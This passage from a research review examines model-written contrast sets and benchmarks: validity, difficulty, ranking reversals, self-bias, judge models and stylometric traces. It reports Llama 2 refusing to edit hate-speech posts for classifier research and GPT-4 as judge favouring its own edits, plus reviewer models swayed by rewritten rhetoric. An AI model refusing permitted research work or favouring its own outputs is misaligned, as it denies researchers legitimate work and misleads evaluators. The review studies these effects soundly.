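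The researchers also had the model write more candidates than they needed, then filtered them with further model calls. For questions, the model wrote eight per passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed every filter. Adding a filter to remove questions that restated the negation raised the validity of CondaQA questions from 68.7% to 81.2%. Listing types of reasoning in the prompt raised the validity of DROP questions from 43.8% to 75.0%, but a similar list lowered that of CondaQA questions from 81.2% to 37.5%.

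Validity was lower in the large sample for six of the seven kinds of output. With only 16 outputs, each one counts for six percentage points, so a prompt can look good partly by luck. If errors were independent, only about 61% of the CondaQA groups would have none. The team therefore removed faulty items by hand before testing any models.

### What other researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues asked 16 other language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare human-written and model-written versions as if they were building the test themselves. Participants saw the two versions in random order and chose the one that better fitted the specification or declared a tie. They judged 125 pairs of edits and 63 pairs of questions.

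They preferred the model's paraphrase edits in 32.3% of pairs and the human ones in 19.3%. The model's lead was smaller for scope edits (38.7% to 35.5%) and DROP questions (25.0% to 18.8%). They chose the human version more often only for compositional edits, by 34.4% to 18.8%. Each comparison covers only 31 or 32 pairs, so the model's lead on scope edits is a single pair (12 to 11).

The model's advantage grows if we count only the pairs in which both the participant and the researcher considered the model's version valid. But this filter removes faulty model versions without removing faulty human ones, so it favours the model. The study supports the claim that the model's versions were better less strongly than the claim that experts could not tell they were worse.

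The participants also missed faults, accepting 78.1% of the model's compositional edits as valid, while the researcher who had checked the prompts accepted 53.1% of them. They were stricter with some of the human-written edits, accepting only 61.3% of the scope edits from the original dataset. Gill and colleagues think the original workers had read the instructions loosely and added some flair, which looked like an error next to a version that followed the rules exactly.

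### Scores and rankings on the two versions

For the benchmark, the team hired 59 people to answer the generated questions and kept the questions on which at least two out of three people agreed. This left 44 complete CondaQA groups and 50 DROP pairs of a question and its compositional edit. Seven models answered the human-written and model-written versions five times each. The table shows their average consistency in percent.

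| Target model | CondaQA groups, human-written | CondaQA groups, model-written | DROP pairs, human-written | DROP pairs, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.5 | 44.5 | 30.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 50.9 | 29.2 | 63.6 |
| o3-mini | 40.5 | 47.3 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 39.5 | 58.0 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0 | 40.9 | 25.2 | 35.2 |
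| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.9 | 44.5 | 23.2 | 48.4 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written DROP pairs than on the human-written ones, by 10 to 34 points. Part of this gap is probably because the human-written questions were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on them, 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 questions from the original DROP test set, and 83.9 on the generated questions, measured by overlap with the correct answers. By this measure, GPT-4-Turbo's questions were about as hard as ordinary DROP questions, but easier than the ones experts had chosen to edit. A hard starting question lowers consistency even when the edit is easy.

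The CondaQA results are more mixed. Five models did better on the model-written groups, but Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, by 12 and 14.5 points. Both had trouble with the generated affirmative edits, and Gill and colleagues found no explanation in the logs. Averaged over the seven models, consistency was nearly the same on the human-written groups (43.3%) and the model-written ones (44.5%).

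The gap is clearer in parts of the test. Average accuracy on questions about unedited passages was 71.6% for the human version and 80.4% for the model's. When a group contained only the original passage and its scope edit, average consistency was 52.1% for the human version and 63.2% for the model's. The generated questions were easier, and the scope edits probably were too, but the evidence that whole groups were easier comes mainly from DROP. Because both the questions and the edits had new authors, the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

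The model rankings on CondaQA changed a lot. GPT-4o came last on the human-written groups and first on the model-written ones, while Gemini and Llama fell from the top two places to the bottom two. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.97, and −1 would be a complete reversal. Someone choosing a model with the generated test would have picked the one that did worst on the original. (Self-bias might have helped the OpenAI models here, but they had no similar advantage on DROP.)

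Some of this reversal is noise, since four of the models were within 1.4 points of each other on the human-written groups and one group out of 44 is worth 2.3 points. The large moves by GPT-4o and Gemini are harder to explain that way, although a different sample of passages might have made them smaller. On DROP, where the models' scores were further apart, only models next to each other in the ranking swapped places. A model-written test may be good enough to separate models of very different ability but unreliable for ranking models of similar ability.

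### How a test can be valid and still be easier

An item is valid if it follows the rules of the test and has the correct answer. It is harder the more often the target models get it wrong. Many items can satisfy the same rules, and writers who choose the simplest ones will produce a valid but easy test.

One CondaQA passage describes a college song that is "rarely heard today". The question asks whether the composer's estate would now be earning noticeable royalties if he had copyrighted it, and the answer is no. An affirmative edit has to remove the negation. The human editor wrote that the song was an immediate success and that the college still uses it. Replacing "rarely" with "often" would also be valid, and Gill and colleagues requested this kind of change in their final prompt. But a model answering the question would have less to infer, since the passage would state directly that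 people often hear the song today.

An edit that follows the rules more closely can therefore look better to an expert but be easier for a model. The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human ones. Filtering may also have made the generated questions easier. A model used as a filter may reject a good question because the question is too hard for it, and requiring two of three people to agree can remove hard questions along with ambiguous ones.

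Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, found that when models were asked to turn a contradiction into an entailment in inference data, they sometimes just copied one sentence over the other. The label is then correct, because a sentence follows from itself, but the item tests almost nothing. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave a perfect score to the copies the researchers examined. Copying was rare, though, making up at most 4.3% of any model's edits.

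A test can be hard because its items are faulty, so difficulty alone does not show that a test is good. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six to eight models write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, then measured how well each item separated strong models from weak ones. The models that wrote more broken items tended to write items that separated strong and weak models less well, with a correlation of about −0.62. Many of the tests that seemed hard were flawed or ambiguous. Comparing the difficulty of human and model edits is therefore informative only after removing the invalid ones, as Gill and colleagues did for the generated items.

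### Edits that fail to change the label

Two other studies used the edits mainly as training data. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect sexism and hate speech and tested them on posts from other sources. The training sets were the same size and combined original posts with edits by people, Polyjuice, ChatGPT or Flan-T5 (a smaller open model). For hate speech, human edits gave the best results and ChatGPT's came close. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits did best.

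The researchers had assumed that every automatic edit changed the label, as their prompts to ChatGPT and Flan-T5 requested. Two of them then checked 600 of these edits without looking at the originals and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not changed the label. Flan-T5, for instance, turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is still sexist. ChatGPT was the most reliable of the three models, but it failed to change the label in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits.

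The original projects had checked the human edits and removed invalid ones, but nobody checked the automatic edits before training, so some of the human advantage may come from the checking. ChatGPT's hate speech edits were also surprisingly useful for training, given that 42% of their labels were wrong. In a test set, random errors at that rate would shrink a ten-point gap between two classifiers to less than two points.

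The automatic editors also changed either too little or too much. In the sexism data, people changed an average of 2.4 tokens per post and ChatGPT changed 11.6. For hate speech, the averages were 6.7 and 14.5. Flan-T5 and Polyjuice changed fewer than three in both datasets, which was often too little to alter the label. Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier for a classifier to learn than the human ones. Similarly, Gill and colleagues later found that generated questions were easier to answer.

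### Human and model edits of the same items

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to comparing human and model edits of the same texts. They gave six models the film reviews and SNLI pairs that crowd workers had edited for Kaushik and colleagues, along with a set of hate speech posts. Each prompt included the most similar example of a human edit and three steps: find the words that determine the label, choose replacements, and put them into the text.

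The table covers the human editors and four of the models. The flip rate is the percentage of edits that a trained classifier assigned to the intended label. The amount of change is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original, so it can be greater than 1.

| Editor | Amount of change, reviews | Flip rate, reviews | Flip rate, premises | Flip rate, hypotheses | Flip rate, hate speech |
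|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.16 | 81.2 | – | – | – |
| Crowd workers | 0.14 | 85.7 | 59.1 | 79.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 79.5 | 35.5 | 41.5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 94.0 | 57.1 | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.37 | 93.5 | 41.1 | 46.6 | – |
| Mistral 56B | 0.57 | 95.5 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 70.3 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model whose edits were about as small as people's, but its flip rates were lower. GPT-4 flipped more reviews than people did but made about twice as many changes. Llama 2 often changed so much that it was closer to writing a new review than editing the old one, and its safety training prevented it from editing the hate speech at all.

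The flip rate is a poor measure of validity. Crowd workers' edits to premises scored only 59.1%, even though three other workers had checked each pair, so the classifier probably misread many of the edits. Because a subtle edit counts as a failure when it fools the classifier, the flip rate favours obvious edits. *iFlip* (2026) still uses this kind of measure, counting how often a model's prediction changes. This is reasonable because it uses the measure to explain that model's decisions, but the same number would be misleading as a quality check on a test set.

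Nguyen and colleagues also trained classifiers on the edits. For film reviews, model edits were nearly as useful as human ones. Accuracy on expert-edited reviews was 86.3% after training without edits, 92.0% with human edits and 88–90% with model edits. The difference was much larger for inference, where human edits raised accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 71.9% to 76.7% and model edits lowered it to between 49% and 64%. Wrong labels are a likely reason, though the study does not isolate their effect. When the test set was the crowd workers' own edits, the human training edits also had an advantage because they came from the same group of editors.

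Across models, smaller edits tended to be more useful for training, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.60. This supports the usual advice to keep edits small, but the comparison included few editors, and the weaker models could have been worse in other ways too.

### Judges that accept the label they are given

If models often miss the intended label, another model could check their work. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 4, how well human-written edits matched a given label, which was either correct or wrong. A score of 3 or 4 counted as agreement.

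GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did fairly well on film reviews, where they accepted 22.6% and 1.1% of the wrong labels, respectively. On inference pairs, GPT-3.5 accepted about 95% of the wrong labels and GPT-4 about 41%. Checking labels this way would miss many errors, particularly on inference, where the rewriters made the most.

Asking the models to choose a label themselves gave better results than asking them to confirm a wrong one. GPT-4 then labelled 59.3% of the pairs with edited premises and 75.8% of those with edited hypotheses correctly. These scores are still low for a quality check, so hiding the intended label helps but does not make up for a judge that cannot do the task. (The choice of judge matters more generally when checking rewrites.)

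GPT-4 also tended to give its own edits higher scores when it rated edits on whether they achieved the target label, avoided unnecessary changes and seemed realistic. On hate speech, its own edits averaged 3.67 and the human ones 3.26. On inference, its edits also came first, but by only 0.01 points for premises and 0.09 for hypotheses. On film reviews, it rated Mistral 56B highest, its own edits slightly lower and both groups of human editors well below, so it seems to have rated model-written reviews higher in general.

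Nguyen and colleagues looked at 14 reviews for which GPT-4 had rated its own edit above the expert's on all three criteria, and disagreed with it on 12. GPT-4's edits had removed or softened passages about torture or sex that had nothing to do with the verdict. The researchers suspect that safety training made GPT-4 prefer text without harmful content. Fourteen reviews are too few to establish the cause, but GPT-4 did make off-target changes and rate the resulting edits highly. A test set built from such edits would confound a review's verdict with how explicit it is.

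### Whether stronger rewriters have closed the gap

Gill and colleagues studied only two datasets, tested models on about 50 groups or pairs from each, and relied on one researcher's judgement of validity. Their rewriter is also more than two years old. A current model would probably produce more valid scope and compositional edits, since the older model's failures on these came largely from not following complicated instructions. It is less clear that a current model's questions would be harder. The researchers optimised their prompts for validity, and they note that optimising for difficulty would require repeated rounds of checking, human answers and tests on models. Selecting items because current models fail on them could also make the text artificial.

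Later work on newer rewriters only partly answers the question. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edits of SNLI hypotheses and selected 10% of them for manual review. Reviewing that sample can estimate the error rate but leaves most of the errors in the test set.

Models still have difficulty keeping edits small. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to change an input so that their own prediction would change. On income data, they succeeded 97.1% of the time when they could change as much as they liked, but only 36.3% when they had to make the smallest possible change. OpenAI's o3 managed around 40%, and more capable models were not clearly better. These figures may overstate the problem for test writing, because the models also had to predict their own behaviour, which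 writing a contrast set doesn't require.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found similar failures in medicine. Six models wrote 900 edits of clinical questions, each meant to change the answer, and only 25.3% were valid. Of the invalid edits, 57.3% left the answer unchanged and 26.0% changed too much. Results varied widely between models, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, produced valid edits about two thirds of the time. The study included no human edits, so it shows that some recent models still fail often, but not how well people would have done.

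Newer models seem better at writing complete test items. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5-mini produced the fewest broken items (3.5%), and its items best separated strong models from weak ones. But models' ability to write tests correlated only loosely (about 0.37) with their ability to answer them, so the strongest available model may not write the best test. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two judge models compared problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, and preferred the generated problems on average. The judges were rating clarity and depth of reasoning, though, and Gill and colleagues' preference study shows why such ratings cannot replace measuring how often models get the problems wrong.

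There is also contrary evidence on rankings. *SHELF* (2026), which builds a synthetic library catalogue for testing models, repeats Gill and colleagues' warning but also cites work by Majurski and Matuszek in which model-written tests based on real documents reproduced the rankings from human-written ones. Those tests were whole benchmarks, which can rank models correctly without the small, controlled changes that a contrast set needs.

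None of these newer studies repeats the comparison on CondaQA and DROP with a stronger rewriter, so they don't show whether the gap in difficulty has closed. The gap in validity has probably narrowed for simple edits, where GPT-4-Turbo's validity already exceeded 95%, but models still make mistakes on small edits that must change the answer.

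## Audits that search model-written test items for traces of their author

Comparing model-written items with human ones requires a human version of the test, which most new tests don't have. Researchers can still look for traces of the author in the items themselves. They can hide part of each item and see whether the answer can be guessed from the rest, or check whether the model that wrote a test scores better on it than its results on other tests would predict. Both kinds of audit have found clear traces, though mostly in text that models wrote from scratch.

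### Hypotheses that give the answer away

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, extended their earlier study of SNLI. They gave each model the instructions that the crowd workers had received and had it write new hypotheses for about a third of the training premises. They then checked 300 pairs per model by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% of the original ones. (They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77.0% of its labels.)

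The table shows how often a BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the right label. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

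GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but its hypotheses also made the labels easiest to guess without the premise, so checking labels does not reveal this problem. The classifier trained on human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on others written by humans. GPT-4 apparently shares many of the crowd workers' habits and follows them more consistently.

GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by saying that the people in it were "swimming in a pool", a phrase that appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. The most frequent give-away word for contradictions in SNLI, "sleeping", occurs only 1,747 times. A simple classifier restricted to ten words scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses but barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

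Some of the give-away words came from the prompt, whose example of a neutral hypothesis contained "Someone" and "catch". Nearly every Llama 2 hypothesis containing "Someone" was neutral.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. SNLI mixes the habits of many people, while each generated set comes from a single model. The instructions also told writers not to reuse the same sentence, but each request to a model covered a single premise, so the model had no access to its earlier hypotheses. A prompt that listed them might have reduced the repetition, but Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt.

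They also looked for stereotypes, by measuring which words occur together more often than chance would predict:

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) p(w₂)) ]

In both the human and the generated hypotheses, words for men were associated with work, violence and sport, and words for women with appearance, housework and leisure. Among the exceptions, Llama 2 and Mistral linked "woman" with "scientist". The generated hypotheses mentioned race much less often than the human ones, and no clear racial pattern emerged.

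GPT-4's contradictions sometimes reversed gender stereotypes. When a premise mentioned women, the words most typical of the contradictions included "suits", "men", "meeting" and "business". This could be a problem for a test that compares how a model treats men and women, because the rewriter may have changed more than the gender.

Citing *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Proebsting and Poliak caution that target models may not rely on these cues. The risk also depends on what the rewriter edits. A stock phrase like the swimming pool can distinguish the two versions if the rewriter changes the hypothesis, but not if it changes only the premise.

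### Giveaways in multiple-choice and safety tests

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, ran a similar audit on multiple-choice tests. They trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, which draws on human exams and has four options per question. On MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the total to ten, it reached 41%, although guessing would give only 10%. It reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model.

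These tests differ in more than their authors, so the increase may have other causes too. The small model also needed training to find most of the cues. Without training, it scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues showed it the MMLU-Pro options. Some items are easy to repair. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* describes a model that found the answer without the question by choosing the one option that didn't belong in a kitchen. It could no longer do this once the options were all of the same kind.

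Safety tests can have the same problem. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* examined a 2022 collection of human-written and model-written questions and found hints in some answer options. When a program grouped questions from the same category by meaning, the human-written and model-written ones formed separate clusters. The models under test also responded very differently to the two groups. The human-written questions had quality problems too.

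### Measuring whether a model gains on its own test

A high score on one's own test could just mean that the test is easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that take the same test. The relative score r of a model M on a test T is

r(M, T) = accuracy of M on T / average accuracy of the reference models on T

and the model's self-bias is

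B(M) = r(M, its own test) − r(M, a human-written test)

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test and 50% on the human test, while the reference models average 60% and 50%, respectively. Its relative scores are 1.1 and 1.0, so its self-bias is 0.1.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding. The human-written tests were MATH and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

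Some of the models had probably been trained on the human tests, which would inflate their scores on those tests. This would make their self-bias look smaller and the other models' self-bias look larger. The averages should be unaffected, though, because the seven models were also the reference group. A group's relative scores on any one test must average 1, so the human test drops out of the average.

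Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible sources of self-bias separately.

| Source | Questions | Labels | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human-written, paraphrased by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topic | The model's own, paraphrased by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Human-written | The model's own | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Total self-bias | The model's own | The model's own | 0.103 | 0.058 |

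Wrong labels matter most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it gives the wrong answer when writing the label and again when taking the test, it gets credit for the error. Yuan and colleagues prove that this helps on average. If there are T models and pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, the average gain from using one's own labels instead of those of a randomly chosen model is

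(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models give the same answers. If two models always give different answers, each scores 100% against its own labels and averages 50% when the labels come from one of the two models chosen at random.

The same thing could happen with label-flipping edits. The studies of hate speech and sexism showed that models often fail to flip a label when asked to. If the rewriter wrongly classifies its edit as successful, it may make the same mistake as the target model and be marked correct. Having people check the labels would remove this advantage.

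### How much comes from rewriting alone

The style measurement is the closest direct estimate of what rewriting alone adds, because the model changed only the wording of questions from the human tests and the labels stayed the same. The gain was about 0.02 out of a total self-bias of 0.10 in mathematics, and about 0.006 out of 0.06 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, a gain of 0.02 equals 1.4 percentage points, which could reorder two models only if their scores were nearly equal.

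The estimate is rough. The three parts add up to more than the total (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so they overlap, and the share due to style depends on how one divides the overlap. The tests had about 50 questions per subtopic, which makes a figure as small as 0.006 hard to distinguish from zero. MMLU-Pro is also only partly human-written, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of its wrong options.

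The topic figure is less certain than the style figure because OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for the human annotators, both paraphrasing the questions and supplying the labels. Any mistakes it shares with one of the seven models would count as part of that model's topic bias.

Unlike a paraphrase, which should preserve the question's meaning, a counterfactual edit has to change part of it, so the rewriter has more choices to make, such as which detail to alter and what to replace it with. The style figure therefore leaves out any advantage a model gets from those choices.

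### Pooling several rewriters

To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues first had the models share lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions (cross-paraphrasing), and revise their labels after seeing the other models' answers (label calibration). They then combined the tests from several models into a single test of the same size.

The table shows some of the results, now with up to 16 reference models. A higher correlation between the models' scores on the generated test and the human one is better. Each cell gives results for mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning, in that order.

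| Version of the generated test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human test |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.121 / 0.080 / 0.110 | 0.79 / 0.68 / 0.65 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 / 0.076 / 0.111 | 0.80 / 0.68 / 0.65 |
| Label calibration only | 0.111 / 0.058 / 0.102 | 0.83 / 0.71 / 0.66 |
| All three changes to items | 0.100 / 0.052 / 0.093 | 0.84 / 0.71 / 0.66 |
| The same, pooled equally | 0.022 / 0.008 / 0.018 | 0.92 / 0.80 / 0.78 |
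| The same, pooled with weights | 0.014 / 0.001 / 0.005 | 0.94 / 0.83 / 0.81 |

Cross-paraphrasing alone made little difference, which fits the small style figure. Pooling accounted for most of the drop in self-bias, but much of that drop follows from arithmetic. When seven models contribute equally, each has an advantage on only the seventh of the questions it wrote, and its rivals have the same advantage on theirs. The higher correlation with the human test is better evidence that pooling improves a test.

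The weights are set iteratively, starting with equal weights for every author's test. Each round calculates every model's score on the pooled test, then reweights each author's test by how closely the scores on it correlate with the pooled scores. This repeats until the weights settle. An author whose test produces unusual results therefore counts for less. Yuan and colleagues found that these weights tracked measured self-bias better than weights based on accuracy or estimated self-bias.

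However, the rule treats agreement as a sign of quality, so it cannot detect a bias that most of the models share. Models are likely to share biases. In the SNLI audit, a classifier trained on Llama 2's hypotheses correctly classified 81% of GPT-4's, so pooling the two models' hypotheses would not have removed the cue.

Paraphrasing a model's text with a second model doesn't hide which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time. After GPT-4o mini had paraphrased all the answers, a retrained classifier was still right 91.4% of the time. With summaries, which keep little of the wording, accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the models' answers evidently differ in content as well as phrasing.

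If different rewriters produce the two members of a counterfactual pair, the members will differ in style as well as in the chosen property. Pooling several rewriters' work is safer if one rewriter writes both members of each pair and the rewriters take turns across pairs.

### Separating the test writer from the judge

Many tests use a judge model to score free text, which has no single correct label as a multiple-choice question does. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this kind of scoring in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. The main experiment covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, for which the models had relatively little training text.

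Self-bias here is the difference between the rank a model gives itself and the average rank it gets from the other two:

bias(M) = rank of M according to M − average rank of M according to the others

A negative number means that the model favours itself, because 1 is the best rank. On average over the four languages, every model ranked itself first. On Gemini's own test, for instance, the average rank was 1.22 for Gemini, 1.53 for GPT-4.1 and 1.56 for Claude.

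To separate the two roles, Xu and colleagues used an independent translation metric to score translations of model-written texts. They also had the models judge translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

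All three models showed more bias when judging than when writing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because models that both wrote and judged showed more bias than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less bias when doing both than when only judging, so the case for compounding is clearest for Claude. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the human-written texts were different from the model-written ones.

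The size of these figures also depends on the peers. If each peer rates itself too high and its rivals too low, a model's rating of itself looks more inflated than it is. The independent metric removes this problem from the judging but not from the writing.

Part of the writer's advantage came from garbled texts. Gemini got stuck repeating the same phrase in 22.3% of its Bemba and Aymara texts, GPT-4.1 in 5.8%, and Claude in none. Gemini was somewhat better than the others at translating its own garbled texts into clean English. The writer's bias also shrank when Xu and colleagues kept only the quarter of each model's texts that least resembled its other texts. Compared with a random quarter, the bias went from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude.

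### What this means for English prompts

The bias mostly went away when the models wrote in English. For texts to be translated from English into Bemba and Aymara, the writer's bias was between −0.08 and 0.05. These translations are difficult, so the low bias is not just a result of scores being close to the maximum, as almost all were in Chinese-to-English translation.

A second experiment used open-ended chatbot prompts. When each model did both jobs in English, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias (−0.02 and 0.01), but GPT-4.1 scored −0.21, about the same as in Bemba. GPT-4.1 also ranked its two rivals more favourably than the other models did, by about 0.11 each, so this score overstates its preference for itself.

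Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker signatures in English, where the three models used equally varied vocabulary. The English signatures were weaker on the properties they measured, but Sun and colleagues' classifier could almost always identify which model wrote an answer to an English prompt. The two results are compatible because a text can have a recognisable style without being easier for the model that wrote it.

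Several teams have checked their own English-language or coding tests for favouritism and found little. Three models from different companies each wrote 684 candidate tasks for *DevBench* (2026), a coding test. Models did only slightly better on tasks written by a model from the same company, and the difference was not statistically significant. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), whose tasks were written and reviewed by DeepSeek models, concludes that this probably favours DeepSeek models, but only minimally.

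Two other checks are less convincing. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports a bias index near zero and that none of four model families came first on the test it had generated. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 did not beat the Gemini models on scenarios that GPT-4.1 had written. These rankings don't rule out bias, because a weaker model can gain from writing a test and still lose to a stronger one. A stronger check would compare each model's score on its own test with the score predicted from its results on other tests. The creators of a test also have an interest in finding it fair.

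These results are consistent with those of Yuan and colleagues, who also tested in English but found that wrong labels were the largest source of self-bias. Translation tests have no labels for the model that wrote them to get wrong, and coding tests can be checked by running the program. For English prompts with independently checked answers, the remaining advantage from style seems small. This is less certain when the same model also judges the answers.

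### When a model edits instead of writing from scratch

Most of these audits concern text that a model wrote from scratch. An edit keeps part of the original, which leaves less room for the rewriter's habits. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared about 5,000 human texts, 40,000 generated ones and 273,000 edited ones on 14 features of style, such as sentence length and variety of words.

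Generated English text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and used words more evenly. In contrast, the low-resource texts in the translation study were less varied than human writing. A simple classifier using these features could separate generated English text from human text more than 90% of the time. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and word use less even. Its clearest effect was on lexical density, the share of words that carry content. The 14 features were much worse at separating edited text from human text.

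More powerful detectors can still find the edits. Shan and colleagues report that neural networks trained to detect them did much better than the style features. *MixDetect* (2026), which labels individual words as edited or not, can also sort whole texts into human, edited and generated, scoring 0.916 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The edits in Shan and colleagues' study were general improvements, such as fixing grammar or changing the tone, and the prompts asked for changes to 30% to 70% of the text. Swapping a few words in a contrast set should leave a fainter trace.

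People are a poor substitute for such detectors. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), seven participants tried to pick which prompt in each pair a real person had written, and they often chose the rewritten one. The rewrites looked natural to these few readers, but a target model may respond to differences that readers miss.

Even a natural-looking rewrite can change what a text suggests about its writer. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) trained classifiers to predict personal traits from writing and applied them to texts before and after a language model rewrote them. After rewriting, the predicted writer was considerably older (an effect of 1.09 standard deviations) and more concerned with morality (0.61). When a test compares a person's original message with a model's rewrite, the two may therefore differ in these apparent traits as well as in the property the test is meant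 to vary.

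## Theory and known-answer experiments on cancelling a rewriter's side effects

Comparing a person's original text with a model's rewrite measures both the effect of the property the researcher wanted to change and the effect of being rewritten at all. Comparing two rewrites can separate these effects, under assumptions set out in a short proof. Some of the evidence comes from known-answer experiments, in which researchers plant a correlation in real data so that they know what result a correct method should give.

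### What a comparison with the original measures

Much of this work concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If longer answers score higher, the reward model may be rewarding length itself, or longer answers may simply be more helpful. To tell these apart, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat a text as a function of three kinds of feature:

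text = Y(W, Z, ξ)

W is 1 if the text has the target attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Z stands for features the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language. ξ (xi) stands for features the rewriter may disturb, such as grammar, wording and formatting.

Let R be the score that a text receives. The average treatment effect is the average change in score when W goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes:

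ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same text with and without the attribute, and E is the average over all texts. The effect on the treated (ATT) averages only over texts that originally had the attribute, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) averages only over those that lacked it. The two can differ, because making a helpful answer less helpful may lower the score by more than making an unhelpful answer more helpful would raise it.

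Only one of the two versions exists in the data. A one-sided design has a model write the other and compares it with the original. Suppose that being rewritten changes the score by d on average, for instance because the rewriter also corrects typing errors. If the effects add up, the comparison gives

- effect of W − d, for originals that had the attribute
- effect of W + d, for originals that lacked it

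Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce d. The two errors cancel in the ATE if half of the originals had the attribute and d is the same for both halves. But d depends on the originals, since rewriting can improve a messy text more than a tidy one.

One-sided designs are still in use. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) studies whether polite prompts lead to longer and therefore more expensive responses. It has a model rewrite each prompt in the opposite tone and compares the responses to the original and the rewrite, assuming that the rewriter changes little else.

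Results from *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) suggest how that expectation can fail. In the study, models rewrote research papers to make their rhetoric more positive or more negative, and other models reviewed them. One reviewer model gave 89% of the originals at least a weak accept. This rate rose by 8.3 percentage points when the rewrites made the rhetoric about evidence more positive, but it also rose by 3.3 points when they made it more negative. Comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of 5.0 points. The 3.3-point rise may be partly chance. Another reviewer model's rate fell by 19.2 points after the negative rewrites, so no single correction for the effect of being rewritten would suit every target model.

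### Rewriting twice

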